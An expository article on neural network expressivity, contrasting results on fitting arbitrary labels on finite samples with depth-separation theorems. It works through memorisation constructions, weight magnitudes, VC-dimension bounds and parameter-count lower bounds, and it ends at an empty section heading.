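# Fitting a finite sample and representing a function: two kinds of expressivity result for neural networks

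## Two meanings of "a network can represent this"

The expressivity of a neural network architecture is the range of functions it can compute when its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, may take any values. Theorists measure it in two ways. The first is how large a network must be to return any chosen value at each point in a finite list of data points. Work of this kind goes back to the 1960s, according to *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026). The second is how large a network must be to stay close to a given function across a whole space of inputs.

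Theorems of both kinds are summarized as "this network can represent that", but in one kind the phrase means matching labels on a finite set of points, and in the other it means computing or approximating a function over its inputs. For any million distinct points with any labels, a two-layer network with a million units has weights that match every label. Yet a modest three-layer network can exactly compute certain functions of many variables that every two-layer network approximates poorly unless it has exponentially many units.

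### Networks, depth and width

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns its input when positive and zero otherwise: max(z, 0). With one hidden layer of m such units and an input x of d coordinates, the network computes

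f(x) = v₁·max(⟨w₁, x⟩ + b₁, 0) + … + vₘ·max(⟨wₘ, x⟩ + bₘ, 0),

where ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum of the coordinates of x weighted by those of w. There are two layers of weights in the formula, the w's (with their biases) and the v's, so the network has depth 2. A depth-3 network feeds the outputs of its first hidden layer into a second one before the final sum. Width is the largest number of units in a hidden layer, and size is the total number of units. The depth-2 network above has m(d + 2) parameters. With 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small image, and 1,000 units, that makes 786,000.

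Papers define depth differently. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, count layers of weights. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in their survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, count only hidden layers, so their "1-layer" network has depth 2 by Eldan and Shamir's count.

With three ReLU units on a single input, the network max(x, 0) − 2·max(x − 1, 0) + max(x − 2, 0) forms a tent. It is zero up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to zero at x = 2 and stays there. Sums of enough such tents can approximate any continuous function on an interval. In several dimensions, Cybenko proved in 1989 that depth-2 networks with S-shaped activations can approximate any continuous function on a cube as closely as one likes, and Leshno and colleagues showed in 1993 that any continuous activation other than a polynomial works, including ReLU. Mukherjee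 and Talukdar recount both results. The number of units needed may grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so a theorem about expressivity is informative mainly when it bounds the size of the network.

### Training error and population error

In supervised learning, the sample consists of n independent draws from an unknown probability distribution over input-label pairs. A loss function, such as the squared difference, compares each prediction with its label. The training error of a network is its average loss on the sample, its population error is its expected loss on a fresh draw, and the generalisation gap is the population error minus the training error. A lookup table that stores the n examples and returns zero for any other input has zero training error, but its population error can be anything.

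Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the population error by comparing three members of a class of functions, say all ReLU networks of a given depth and width. Call the member with the lowest population error *best*, the member with the lowest training error *fitted*, and the member that the training algorithm actually returns *trained*. Writing E for population error,

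E(trained) = E(best) + (E(fitted) − E(best)) + (E(trained) − E(fitted)).

E(best) is the approximation error, the lowest population error that any member of the class can reach. The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from having a sample instead of the distribution. The second is the optimisation error, which comes from an algorithm stopping short of the lowest training error. If the three members err on 2%, 7% and 8% of fresh draws, the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors are 2, 5 and 1 percentage points. (Bottou and Bousquet also subtract the error of the best predictor of any kind, which can be above zero when the labels are noisy.) A larger class lowers the approximation error and usually raises the estimation error, while more data lowers the estimation error.

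In this decomposition, a theorem that no small shallow network comes near some target gives a lower bound on the approximation error of such networks. A theorem that a network can fit any labels determines none of the three parts of the error. It shows that the fitted network has zero training error, so that network's generalisation gap equals its population error. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that approximation theory "describes what can be represented before training is considered", and the same is true of results about finite samples.

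### VC dimension and uniform convergence

Low training error is evidence of low population error only if the class of candidate functions is limited in some way. For classifiers with two labels, the standard measure of this limit is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if, for each way of labelling them 0 or 1, some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

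A threshold classifier on a line gives label 1 to every x below some number a and label 0 to the rest. A single point can receive either label, depending on a. No threshold gives 0 to the left of two points and 1 to the right, so the VC dimension of these classifiers is 1. Intervals, which give label 1 inside and 0 outside, shatter any two points but cannot give three points in a row the labels 1, 0, 1, so their VC dimension is 2.

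Uniform convergence means that, for a large enough sample, training error is close to population error for every member of the class at once. It has to hold for every member because the learner chooses one after looking at the data. For one threshold picked in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that its training error is off by more than ε by 2·e^(−2nε²). A computer that stores a as a 64-bit number has at most 2⁶⁴ thresholds to choose from, so the probability that any of them is off by more than ε is at most 2⁶⁵·e^(−2nε²). For ε = 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure, about 9,930 examples are enough for any distribution.

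The general theorem does not need the 64-bit trick. A class of two-label classifiers has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the VC dimension. Keeping only the sign of a network's output makes it a two-label classifier, so the theorem applies to networks too.

### The quantifiers

*Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) defines finite-sample expressivity exactly. A network architecture has it for n points if, for all distinct inputs x₁, …, xₙ and all labels y₁, …, yₙ between −1 and 1, some setting of the weights makes the network output yᵢ at xᵢ for every i. Fitting any such labels exactly is called memorisation, and the architecture's memorisation capacity is the largest n for which this is possible. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by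 width and depth* (2026) treats the same problem under the name of interpolation.

A depth separation has a different form. For each input dimension d, there are an input distribution and a target function g such that some deep network of modest size computes g, while every shallow network of size less than exponential in d differs from g by at least a constant on average over the distribution. Eldan and Shamir proved a theorem of this form for depths 3 and 2. The same g must work against every small shallow network. If g could depend on the shallow network, the result would be trivial, since a network with fixed weights computes only one function.

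| | Finite-sample expressivity | Depth separation |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | For every sample and every labelling, some weights fit | For some distribution and target, every small shallow network errs and some small deep one does not |
| Target values | Arbitrary | Those of one particular function |
| Where the match counts | At n points | On average over a distribution |
| Size grows with | n | d, or another parameter of the target |

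Telgarsky (2021) explains in *Deep learning theory lecture notes* why researchers state separations using average distance. Two functions can be far apart at one point and agree nearly everywhere else, so a large maximum distance would be weak evidence that a shallow network had failed.

The definition of finite-sample expressivity strictly requires a fit to every sample, and many theorems relax this requirement. The 2026 paper on convolutional networks notes that earlier works assume, for example, that the points are well separated or bounded in norm. VC dimension relaxes it further, since it requires only one set of points of a given size to be shattered. For example, the signs of functions on the plane of the form "weighted sum plus a constant" shatter the three corners of a triangle, and the VC dimension is exactly 3. But if three points lie on a line, no such function is positive at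 the outer two and negative at the middle one. These functions can fit any labels on two distinct points, so their memorisation capacity is 2. In general, as Yun and colleagues point out, memorisation capacity never exceeds VC dimension.

### Why the two do not conflict

Suppose we draw n inputs from the distribution used in a depth separation and label them with the values of its target function g. The finite-sample theorem guarantees that some depth-2 network of width n matches g at all n points. The separation shows that every depth-2 network below an exponential width has at least a constant population error. Suppose that width is e^(d/10), which is about 485 million units for d = 200 inputs. (The constant 1/10 is only for illustration; Eldan and Shamir prove that a suitable constant exists without giving its value.) If we draw one million points, the fitted network has one million units,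 so its training error is zero but its population error is at least a constant. All of its errors are at inputs outside the sample. If we draw more than 485 million points, the fitted network may be too wide for the separation to apply.

The tent function above is a simple example of the same thing. It equals zero at x = 0, 2 and 3, so a network with every weight at zero fits those three samples perfectly, yet it outputs zero across the whole tent.

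The VC dimension connects the two notions, because a class of functions that cannot label many points in every possible way cannot approximate well either. *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth* (2021) gives a lower bound on the error when a class approximates functions on the d-dimensional unit cube whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, meaning that the output never changes faster than the input moves. If the class has VC dimension V, then for some such function the error at the worst point is at least V^(−1/d)/9. With d = 10 and V = 10,000 this is about 0.044, and halving the bound takes a VC dimension 1,024 times as large.

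The converse fails. The signs of the functions sin(θx), with a single parameter θ, have infinite VC dimension, because for any k they shatter some set of k points on the line. But every function in the family is 0 at x = 0, so none approximates the constant function 1 with a maximum error below 1. For the same reason, the family cannot fit the label 1 at the point 0, so its memorisation capacity is zero.

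### The contrast drawn in 2016

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the contrast between the two notions explicit in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. The paper is best known for experiments in which standard image classifiers fitted random labels, but they also proved that a depth-2 ReLU network with 2n + d weights can represent any function on any sample of n points in d dimensions. They contrasted this result with four earlier works on depth separation "in function space": Delalleau and Bengio (2011) on networks that add and multiply, Telgarsky (2016) on rapidly oscillating functions, Cohen and Shashua (2016) on convolutional networks, and Eldan and Shamir.

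Zhang and colleagues accepted that, over the whole domain, depth k is in general more powerful than depth k − 1. But they argued that a network's expressive power on a finite sample is "more relevant in practice", and that depth 2 is enough there as soon as the network has more parameters than there are data points, as it usually does in deep learning.

They also considered a way to apply the older results to finite samples. If uniform convergence holds for the shallow networks at sample size n, then a shallow network with a large population error must also have a large training error, so the separation appears in the training error too. But they wrote that this requires a sample size polynomial in the input dimension and exponential in the depth, which they called "clearly unrealistic".

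This argument has considerable merit. Training uses only a finite sample, and a limitation that has no effect on a million examples will not prevent anyone from reaching zero training error on them. It is less clear that "relevant in practice" should mean relevant to the training error. People train networks to use them on new inputs, where the population error matters, and a theorem that holds for all labels holds for meaningless labels as well as correct ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that "not all models that fit the training data well generalize well".

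Whether the finite sample deserves the priority it has been given depends partly on how much data it takes before a depth separation shows up in the training error, and whether that much data could be obtained. It also depends on whether either kind of theorem, given its assumptions, implies anything about error on inputs outside the sample.

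## How a two-layer network fits any labels on n points

Zhang and colleagues prove in about half a page that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct points. The proof constructs the network explicitly, so it also shows what that network outputs at inputs outside the sample.

### The proof

Call the inputs z₁, …, zₙ and the labels y₁, …, yₙ. Choose a direction a, a vector of d numbers, and replace each input zᵢ with the number xᵢ = ⟨a, zᵢ⟩. These n numbers must all be different. Two inputs get the same number only if a is perpendicular to their difference, and the directions perpendicular to a fixed vector form a hyperplane. The n(n − 1)/2 pairs of inputs give finitely many hyperplanes, which have zero total volume, so a direction drawn at random works with probability 1. Renumber the points so that x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ.

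Now place a threshold just before each point, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ, and take the network

c(z) = w₁·max(⟨a, z⟩ − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ·max(⟨a, z⟩ − bₙ, 0).

Every hidden unit has the same input weights a, the biases are −b₁, …, −bₙ, and the w's are the output weights. Fitting the sample means solving n linear equations, c(zᵢ) = yᵢ, for the n unknowns w. The coefficient of wⱼ in equation i is max(xᵢ − bⱼ, 0). If j is larger than i, the threshold bⱼ lies to the right of xᵢ and the coefficient is zero. If j equals i, the coefficient is positive. The matrix of coefficients is therefore lower triangular with a positive diagonal, and the equations can be solved from the top down:

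wᵢ = (yᵢ − w₁(xᵢ − b₁) − … − wᵢ₋₁(xᵢ − bᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ − bᵢ).

The divisor is never zero, so a solution exists for any labels. Unit i is off at x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, so it can correct the output at xᵢ without changing the output at those points. The labels affect only w, so the same a and b work for every labelling of the sample.

### Counting the weights

The network has n output weights, n thresholds and d coordinates of a, for a total of 2n + d weights. CIFAR10, one of the image datasets in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, has n = 50,000 training images. They crop each image to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, so d = 2,352 and the network has 102,352 weights.

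That figure counts a once, although all 50,000 hidden units use it. An ordinary fully connected network stores a separate copy for each unit, so Yun and colleagues put the size of the same network at (d + 2)n, which here is 117.7 million. One can get the saving without tying weights by adding a layer in which a single unit computes ⟨a, z⟩, shifted to be positive on the sample, and passes its output to the n units. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) lists 2n + d among results on the number of units, but 2n + d is the number of weights, and the network has only n units.

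At depth 2, n units is close to the minimum. Yun and colleagues prove that any depth-2 ReLU network with fewer than n − 2 units fails to fit some sample of n points. If the points lie on a line and their labels alternate, the network's output along the line has to turn at each of the n − 2 interior points, and each ReLU unit supplies at most one turn.

### Four points on a line

Take x = 1, 2, 3, 4 with labels 0, 1, 0, 1, and put the thresholds halfway between the points, at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The equations are

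0.5w₁ = 0
1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1
2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 0
3.5w₁ + 2.5w₂ + 1.5w₃ + 0.5w₄ = 1

and the solution is w = (0, 2, −6, 10). The fitted function has slope 2 from 1.5 to 2.5, slope −4 from 2.5 to 3.5, and slope 6 from there on. It matches all four labels, but it reaches 2 and −2 between them.

The proof still works if each threshold sits exactly on the previous point instead of strictly between two points, because the matrix stays triangular. With thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3, the solution is w = (0, 1, −2, 2), and the network joins the four labels by straight lines.

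| x | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | | 1 | | 0 | | 1 | |
| Halfway thresholds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 7 |
| Thresholds on the points | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Both networks have zero training error, and nothing in the sample favours one of them. Adding more points does not remove this ambiguity in general. Xia and Xu (2025), in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, prove that for any finite set of points in two or more dimensions, and any width m of at least 2, some pair of depth-2 ReLU networks with m units agree at every point of the set and differ somewhere else. Neither network can be written with fewer units, so redundant units do not cause the ambiguity. Two networks can differ in this way when a unit outputs zero at every sample point, because its boundary can then move further from the points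 without changing any fitted value. Logistic and hyperbolic tangent units have no flat region, and for networks of these units Xia and Xu construct a finite set of points that distinguishes all such networks of a given width.

### How large the weights get

The length of the weight vector w is at most the length of y divided by the matrix's smallest singular value, which is the smallest factor by which the matrix can scale the length of a vector. Zhang and colleagues remark that bounding the weights is a simple exercise, because the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is the smallest of the differences xᵢ − bᵢ. They are right about the eigenvalue, but it does not bound the weights. The smallest eigenvalue and smallest singular value are equal for a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, but this matrix is triangular and not symmetric, so its smallest singular value can be far below its smallest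 eigenvalue.

For the four points with halfway thresholds, all the eigenvalues are 0.5. Using 0.5 in the bound would limit the length of w to √2/0.5, or about 2.8, but w = (0, 2, −6, 10) has length 11.8. Using the smallest singular value, about 0.058, gives a valid bound of about 24.

Moving the thresholds three quarters of the way towards the next point, to 0.75, 1.75, 2.75 and 3.75, can make the weights much larger. Every eigenvalue is now 0.25, however many points there are. But each slope of the fitted function is four times the change in label minus three times the previous slope, so with alternating labels the slopes roughly triple in magnitude from point to point. With four points, w is (0, 4, −20, 68), and with twenty points the last weight is about 3.1 billion.

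If the thresholds are placed at the projected points themselves, each weight is the change in slope between neighbouring line segments. So if the labels lie between 0 and 1 and neighbouring projections are at least g apart, no weight exceeds 2/g (with the first threshold g below the first point). But g may have to be very small. For n points in the unit ball, no two closer than δ, a lemma in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* guarantees a direction in which the projections have gaps of at least 2 and span a range of at most R = 10n²√(πd)/δ. For 50,000 points, d = 2,352 and δ = 0.1, R is about 2 × 10¹³. If we rescale the range to 1, the guaranteed gap is about 10⁻¹³ and the bound on the output weights is about 2 × 10¹³, not far from the limit of 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen significant digits. This is a worst-case guarantee,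 but typical gaps are also small. Among 50,000 numbers scattered at random over an interval, the closest two are usually about 1/n² of its length apart, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Fitting a sample while keeping the function from changing too fast takes other constructions, with more parameters.

### Everything depends on one direction

The network's output depends on the input z only through ⟨a, z⟩. The cropped CIFAR10 images have 2,352 dimensions, so an input can move in 2,351 independent directions without changing the output. Two very different images get the same output if their projections onto a are equal.

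Take four inputs at the corners of a square, (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), with labels 0, 1, 0, 1. The obvious rule is that the label is 0 on the left side and 1 on the right. The direction a = (1, 2) projects the corners to 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the network with thresholds on the points is the zigzag in the table above. At (2, ½), midway between two corners with label 1, the projection is 3 and the output is 0. At (1, ½), midway between two corners with label 0, the projection is 2 and the output is 1.

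With a = (2, 1) instead, the left corners project to 2 and 3 and the right corners to 4 and 5, so the labels in order of projection are 0, 0, 1, 1. The fitted function is max(t − 3, 0) − max(t − 4, 0) with t = ⟨a, z⟩, and it is correct everywhere on the left and right sides. The theorem applies to both directions, and both networks have zero training error.

The projection direction affects the fit mainly through the order in which it places the points. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted the orders that projection can produce, and for points in general position the number depends only on n and d. Projecting four points in the plane can produce 12 of the 24 possible orders, provided no two of the six lines that join them are parallel. Each order leads to a different function, and the proof picks one without using the labels.

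### Trading width for depth

Zhang and colleagues also extend this result to deeper networks. For every depth k of at least 2, a network with O(n + d) weights and width O(n/k), meaning at most a constant times n/k, can fit any labels on n points. They divide the range of the projections into about k intervals with equally many points in each, and use one layer to fit the points in each interval. A final block of constant depth selects the output for the interval that contains the input's projection.

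A running total would achieve the same result. The n terms of c(z) depend on z only through the projection ⟨a, z⟩, so each hidden layer can compute its share of the terms, add them to the sum so far, and pass on the sum and the projection. One extra unit per layer carries the projection, and two more carry the positive and negative parts of the sum. With 50,000 points and ten hidden layers, that is 5,003 units per layer. The total number of units is still about n, so depth here only spreads them over more layers. To fit samples with fewer than n parameters, deep networks need a different construction and conditions on the points and labels.

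### Earlier results

Theorists knew much of this well before 2016, for other kinds of unit. In 1965 Cover counted the ways in which a hyperplane can split n points into two classes. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation by adding one point at a time. If some hyperplane that achieves a given split of the old points can pass through the new one, a slight shift puts the new point on either side, and the split becomes two. Otherwise it stays one. For a single threshold unit, which returns 1 when its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, the count on n points in general position in d dimensions is

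2·[C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Four corners of a square give 2·(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two missing ones give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones. One unit can produce every labelling of up to d + 1 points, and exactly half of the labellings of 2(d + 1) points.

Baum (1988), in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons*, studied networks with one hidden layer of threshold units. It was already known that n − 1 units are enough to fit any two-class labelling of n points. Baum showed that n/d units, rounded up, are enough for points in general position, and that some labellings need that many. Bubeck and colleagues give a short version of the construction. They swap the labels if the 1s are in the majority, then pass a hyperplane through d points with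 label 1 and no other sample points. Two threshold units, one for each side, mark a slab around the hyperplane thin enough to hold only those d points. They repeat this until every point with label 1 is in a slab. For the CIFAR10 numbers, this takes 11 slabs and 22 units. Bubeck and colleagues extend the idea to ReLU units and arbitrary real labels, using four units for every d points.

Huang and Huang use the triangular matrix in *Bounds on the Number of Hidden Neurons in Multilayer Perceptrons* (1991). They cut off the point farthest from the origin with a hyperplane, then the farthest remaining point, and so on. Each hyperplane becomes a threshold unit, and the matrix of unit outputs, together with a column of ones for the output bias, is triangular with ones on the diagonal. So n − 1 units fit any real labels on any n distinct points. The hyperplanes generally point in different directions,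 so each unit needs its own d weights. If the hyperplanes were parallel, the units could share those d weights, and the network would have about 2n + d weights in total.

*Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* (Pinkus, 1999) proves that n units can fit any labels on n points with any continuous activation that is not a polynomial. The proof also begins by projecting the points onto one direction, but it then derives the fit from universal approximation. If no choice of n units could fit all labels, there would be fixed numbers d₁, …, dₙ, not all zero, such that d₁f(x₁) + … + dₙf(xₙ) = 0 for every network f that reads only the projection. Such networks can approximate any continuous function of the projection arbitrarily well on an interval, so the sum would have to be zero for all those functions too. But it is positive for a function that equals dᵢ at each xᵢ.

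The closest earlier result in deep learning is from Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*. They observed that if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, and the weights up to that layer are random, the matrix of hidden outputs should have full rank, so training only has to solve for the output weights. They called full rank a reasonable assumption and gave sigmoid units as the example. With exactly n ReLU units, the matrix can lack full rank, since a unit that is off at every sample point contributes a column of zeros. Zhang and colleagues prevent this with interleaved thresholds, and they reduce the number of weights from O(dn) to 2n + d by using the same direction for every hidden unit. Livni and colleagues also warned that networks this large "will overfit in any reasonable scenario".

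| Construction, for n = 50,000 and d = 2,352 | Hidden units | Weights | Points | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum | 22 threshold | 52,000 | General position | Two classes |
| Bubeck and colleagues | 88 ReLU | 207,000 | General position | Real |
| Huang and Huang | 49,999 threshold | 117.7 million | Distinct | Real |
| Livni and colleagues | 50,000 sigmoid | 117.7 million | Full rank assumed | Real |
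| Zhang and colleagues | 50,000 ReLU | 102,352 | Distinct | Real |

Baum's network has the fewest weights in the table, about one per image, but it requires the points to be in general position, which here means that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. A single pixel that is black in every image puts the whole sample in one hyperplane. Rajput, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks* that a direct extension of Baum's method to points in an affine subspace of very low dimension needs on the order of n units again.

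## How few parameters suffice to fit n points

With one hidden layer, a ReLU network needs about n units to fit every sample of n points. Extra layers reduce the number of units. They also reduce the number of parameters from order n to order √n if the labels come from a finite list, no two points lie extremely close together, and the weights are allowed hundreds of digits. No ReLU network can do this with fewer than order √n parameters.

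### Two hidden layers

Yun and colleagues proved that a depth-3 ReLU network with hidden layers of widths w₁ and w₂ can fit any labels on any n distinct points when w₁w₂ reaches about 4n. They choose the weights so that each data point activates a different combination of units. Two hidden layers of 448 units are enough for the 50,000 cropped CIFAR10 images, so the network needs 896 hidden units instead of one per image. For a million images in 1,000 classes, three hidden layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units are enough.

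This reduces only the number of units. The two layers of 448 units have about 200,000 connections between them, or four per image, and the connections from the pixels bring the total to about 1.26 million parameters.

The widths cannot shrink much further. A depth-3 ReLU network with 2w₁w₂ + w₂ + 2 < n fails to fit some sample of n points because, as at depth 2, its output along a line cannot change direction often enough. For example, two hidden layers of 157 units are too small to fit every sample of 50,000 points.

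For deeper networks, Yun and colleagues showed that order n connections between hidden layers are enough to fit n points, and they conjectured that memorisation capacity is proportional to the number of parameters at any depth. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* gives a dimension argument for the upper bound in that conjecture. When the n inputs are fixed and the p parameters vary, the vectors of n outputs form a set of dimension at most p, which cannot cover an n-dimensional cube of label vectors if p is below n. So if the labels may be any real numbers in an interval, fitting n points takes at least n parameters at any depth. The results below are for labels from a finite list.

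### Fewer parameters than points

Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, were the first to show that fewer than n parameters can fit n points. They assume that the largest distance between two inputs is less than Δ times the smallest, and prove that order n^(2/3) + log Δ parameters are then enough, even in a network of width 3. Any finite set of distinct inputs meets this condition for some Δ, so the result is useful because the bound grows only logarithmically with Δ.

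Real image data have a small log Δ because pixels take only 256 values. For ImageNet, log₂ Δ is below 17. Park and colleagues calculate that 0.7 million parameters can fit ImageNet's million images in 1,000 classes, and that 4.5 million can fit the 15.8 million labelled boxes of the Open Images V6 dataset.

### Packing labels into weights

In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) reduced the parameter count to order √n, up to logarithmic factors, with a network of width 12. Their result assumes that the points lie in the unit ball and that no two are closer than δ.

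The network begins with the same scaled projection as before, which places the points between 0 and R = 10n²√(πd)/δ, at least 2 apart. The projections therefore have distinct integer parts. Each integer part can serve as its point's address and takes about log₂ R bits to write down.

Next, we sort the points by projection and cut them into blocks of k neighbours. For each block, we concatenate the k addresses into one binary number u and the k labels into another, w. The next part of the network takes a projection x and returns x along with the u and w of its block. As functions of x, u and w are constant on each block and change only in the gaps between blocks. Each changes slope about twice per block, so order n/k parameters are enough to compute them.

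The rest of the network searches the block. Take three points with projections 3.2, 6.4 and 12.7 and labels 2, 1 and 3. With four bits per address and two per label,

u = 0011 0110 1100 (876 in decimal), w = 10 01 11 (39 in decimal).

For the input 6.4, the network extracts the first four bits of u, which encode 3, and tests whether 6.4 lies between 3 and 4, which it does not. The next four bits encode 6, and 6.4 lies between 6 and 7, so the network adds the corresponding two bits of w, which encode 1, to its output. The last address, 12, does not match, so the network adds nothing for it. Since the projections are at least 2 apart, a small ReLU network can perform this test exactly, returning 1 for the matching address and 0 for the others.

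Extracting a bit is also simple. Divide u by a power of 2 to get a fraction b = 0.b₁b₂…bₘ in binary. Its first bit is 1 when b is at least ½. A ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump at ½, but b has only m digits, so if it is below ½ it is at most ½ − 2⁻ᵐ. Two steep units are therefore enough:

b₁ = 2ᵐ·max(b − ½ + 2⁻ᵐ, 0) − 2ᵐ·max(b − ½, 0).

Removing the first digit leaves 2b − b₁, and the next layer repeats the step on this number. (Vardi and colleagues use a repeated tent function for the same purpose.) Each layer has a fixed number of units, so the width stays constant while the depth grows with the number of bits.

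Finding the right block takes order n/k parameters, and searching its k points takes order k·log R layers if labels are no longer than addresses. The sum n/k + k·log R is smallest when k = √(n/log R), where it equals 2√(n·log R). If 1/δ and the number of labels grow no faster than a power of n, this minimum is order √(n·log n).

### What the packing costs

For the CIFAR10 numbers with δ = 0.1, an address takes 45 bits. The best block size is about 33 points, which makes each u 1,485 bits long. Standard hardware works with numbers of 64 bits or fewer.

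Vardi and colleagues proved that a network with only about √n parameters needs many bits per parameter to fit every labelling of n points. If each of p parameters has B bits, the network has at most 2^(pB) settings. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign two-class labels to n points, and each needs its own setting, so pB must be at least n. (If the wiring can vary too, the bound changes by a logarithmic term.) With 64-bit weights, a million points therefore need at least 15,625 parameters at any depth, compared with √n = 1,000. They also showed that, for B up to √n, order n/B parameters of about B bits each are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Depth lets a network use fewer parameters by storing more bits in each.

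The constants are large as well. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* gives an explicit width and depth for a construction of this type. For CIFAR10, these are 4,753 hidden layers of 22 units, or about 2.4 million parameters if the layers are fully connected, compared with 102,352 for the two-layer network with 2n + d weights. With the same d and δ, the deep construction has fewer parameters only from around 40 million points. Vardi and colleagues say that they preferred a simple proof to small constants, so versions with smaller constants surely exist. Still, the √n result describes how the requirement grows, and at the size of most labelled datasets the n^(2/3) construction of Park and colleagues needs fewer parameters.

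### Exchanging width for depth

A network with fewer than √n layers can still save parameters. For a depth L in this range, Vardi and colleagues split the sample into n/L² groups of L² points. For each group, they build a network of constant width and a depth of about L that fits the group and outputs zero on the rest of the sample. These networks, run in parallel and summed, fit the whole sample with order n/L parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

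The 2026 paper *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* expresses the exchange in one formula. For fixed input dimension, separation δ and C possible labels, there are networks of width W with L hidden layers (depth L + 1) that fit any such sample, with

W²L²·log W = O(n(log(1/δ) + log C)).

The networks use their extra width to test several addresses at once. Testing γ addresses in parallel takes a width of about 2^γ and shortens the search accordingly. When log(1/δ), log C and log W are all of order log n, W²L² is of order n, and the paper proves that this order is the best possible.

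A network of this shape has about W²L parameters, so n is roughly the number of parameters times the depth. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a network could fit a million points with one hidden layer of width 1,000 (a million parameters), ten layers of width 100 (100,000 parameters), or a hundred layers of width 10 (10,000 parameters).

### The square-root floor

Since memorisation capacity never exceeds VC dimension, an upper bound on the VC dimension gives a lower bound on the number of parameters needed to memorise n points. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that for ReLU networks with p parameters and depth L, the largest VC dimension lies between constant multiples of pL·log(p/L) and pL·log p. At fixed depth, memorising n points therefore takes at least order n/log n parameters.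 Goldberg and Jerrum's older upper bound, of order p² at any depth, implies that p must be at least of order √n. The construction with order √(n·log n) parameters is within a factor of order √(log n) of this lower bound.

Bartlett and colleagues also use bit extraction to prove their lower bound. Each input in their shattered set selects one of N stored numbers and one of m bit positions, and the network returns the bit at that position. In the simplest version, the network has N + 32m + 2 parameters and 5m + 3 layers. With N = 3,200 and m = 100, a network with 6,402 parameters can produce every labelling of 320,000 points. Extracting several bits at a time gives the extra logarithmic factor in the bound. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that this technique cannot give a stronger bound, because a network with p parameters and L layers can distinguish odd from even integers only up to 2ᵐ,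 with m of order L·log(p/L).

Networks of threshold units have a VC dimension of order p·log p, regardless of depth. A threshold unit outputs only 0 or 1, so it cannot pass on the digits of a long number that are not yet decoded. If some units can copy their input, the lower bound of order pL·log(p/L) applies again.

### Random labels on too many points

A bound on the VC dimension shows that some labelling is out of reach. It leaves open whether the network could fit most labellings, or get nearly all the points right on every one. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, closed off both possibilities for large enough samples. Take a ReLU network with p parameters, m units and L layers, and any n points with

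n ≥ 8pL²·ln(8e·m·p·(L + 1)) + 4·ln(1/η).

Suppose each of the n points is labeled 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. If n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − η every setting of the weights mislabels at least a quarter of the points. For a network with 1,000 parameters, 50 units and three layers, and η = 1%, n ≥ 1.1 million is large enough.

This follows from counting the labellings the network can produce. Any one labelling disagrees with coin tosses at half the points on average, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that it disagrees at fewer than a quarter is at most e^(−n/8). If the network can produce K labellings of the n points, the chance that any of them disagrees at fewer than a quarter is at most K·e^(−n/8). K grows only like a power of n, so this chance is tiny for large n. Bartlett and colleagues later proved that K is at most (4e·n·L)^(pL). This bound replaces L²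 in the condition with L and lowers the 1.1 million in the example to about 393,000.

The theorem holds for any n points, even those placed to make fitting easy. For a shallow network, it leaves a fairly narrow range for the number of points whose labels the network can fit. That number is at least proportional to p, and once n passes a multiple of p·log p, the network fails by a wide margin on most random labellings.

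### Points that lie too close together

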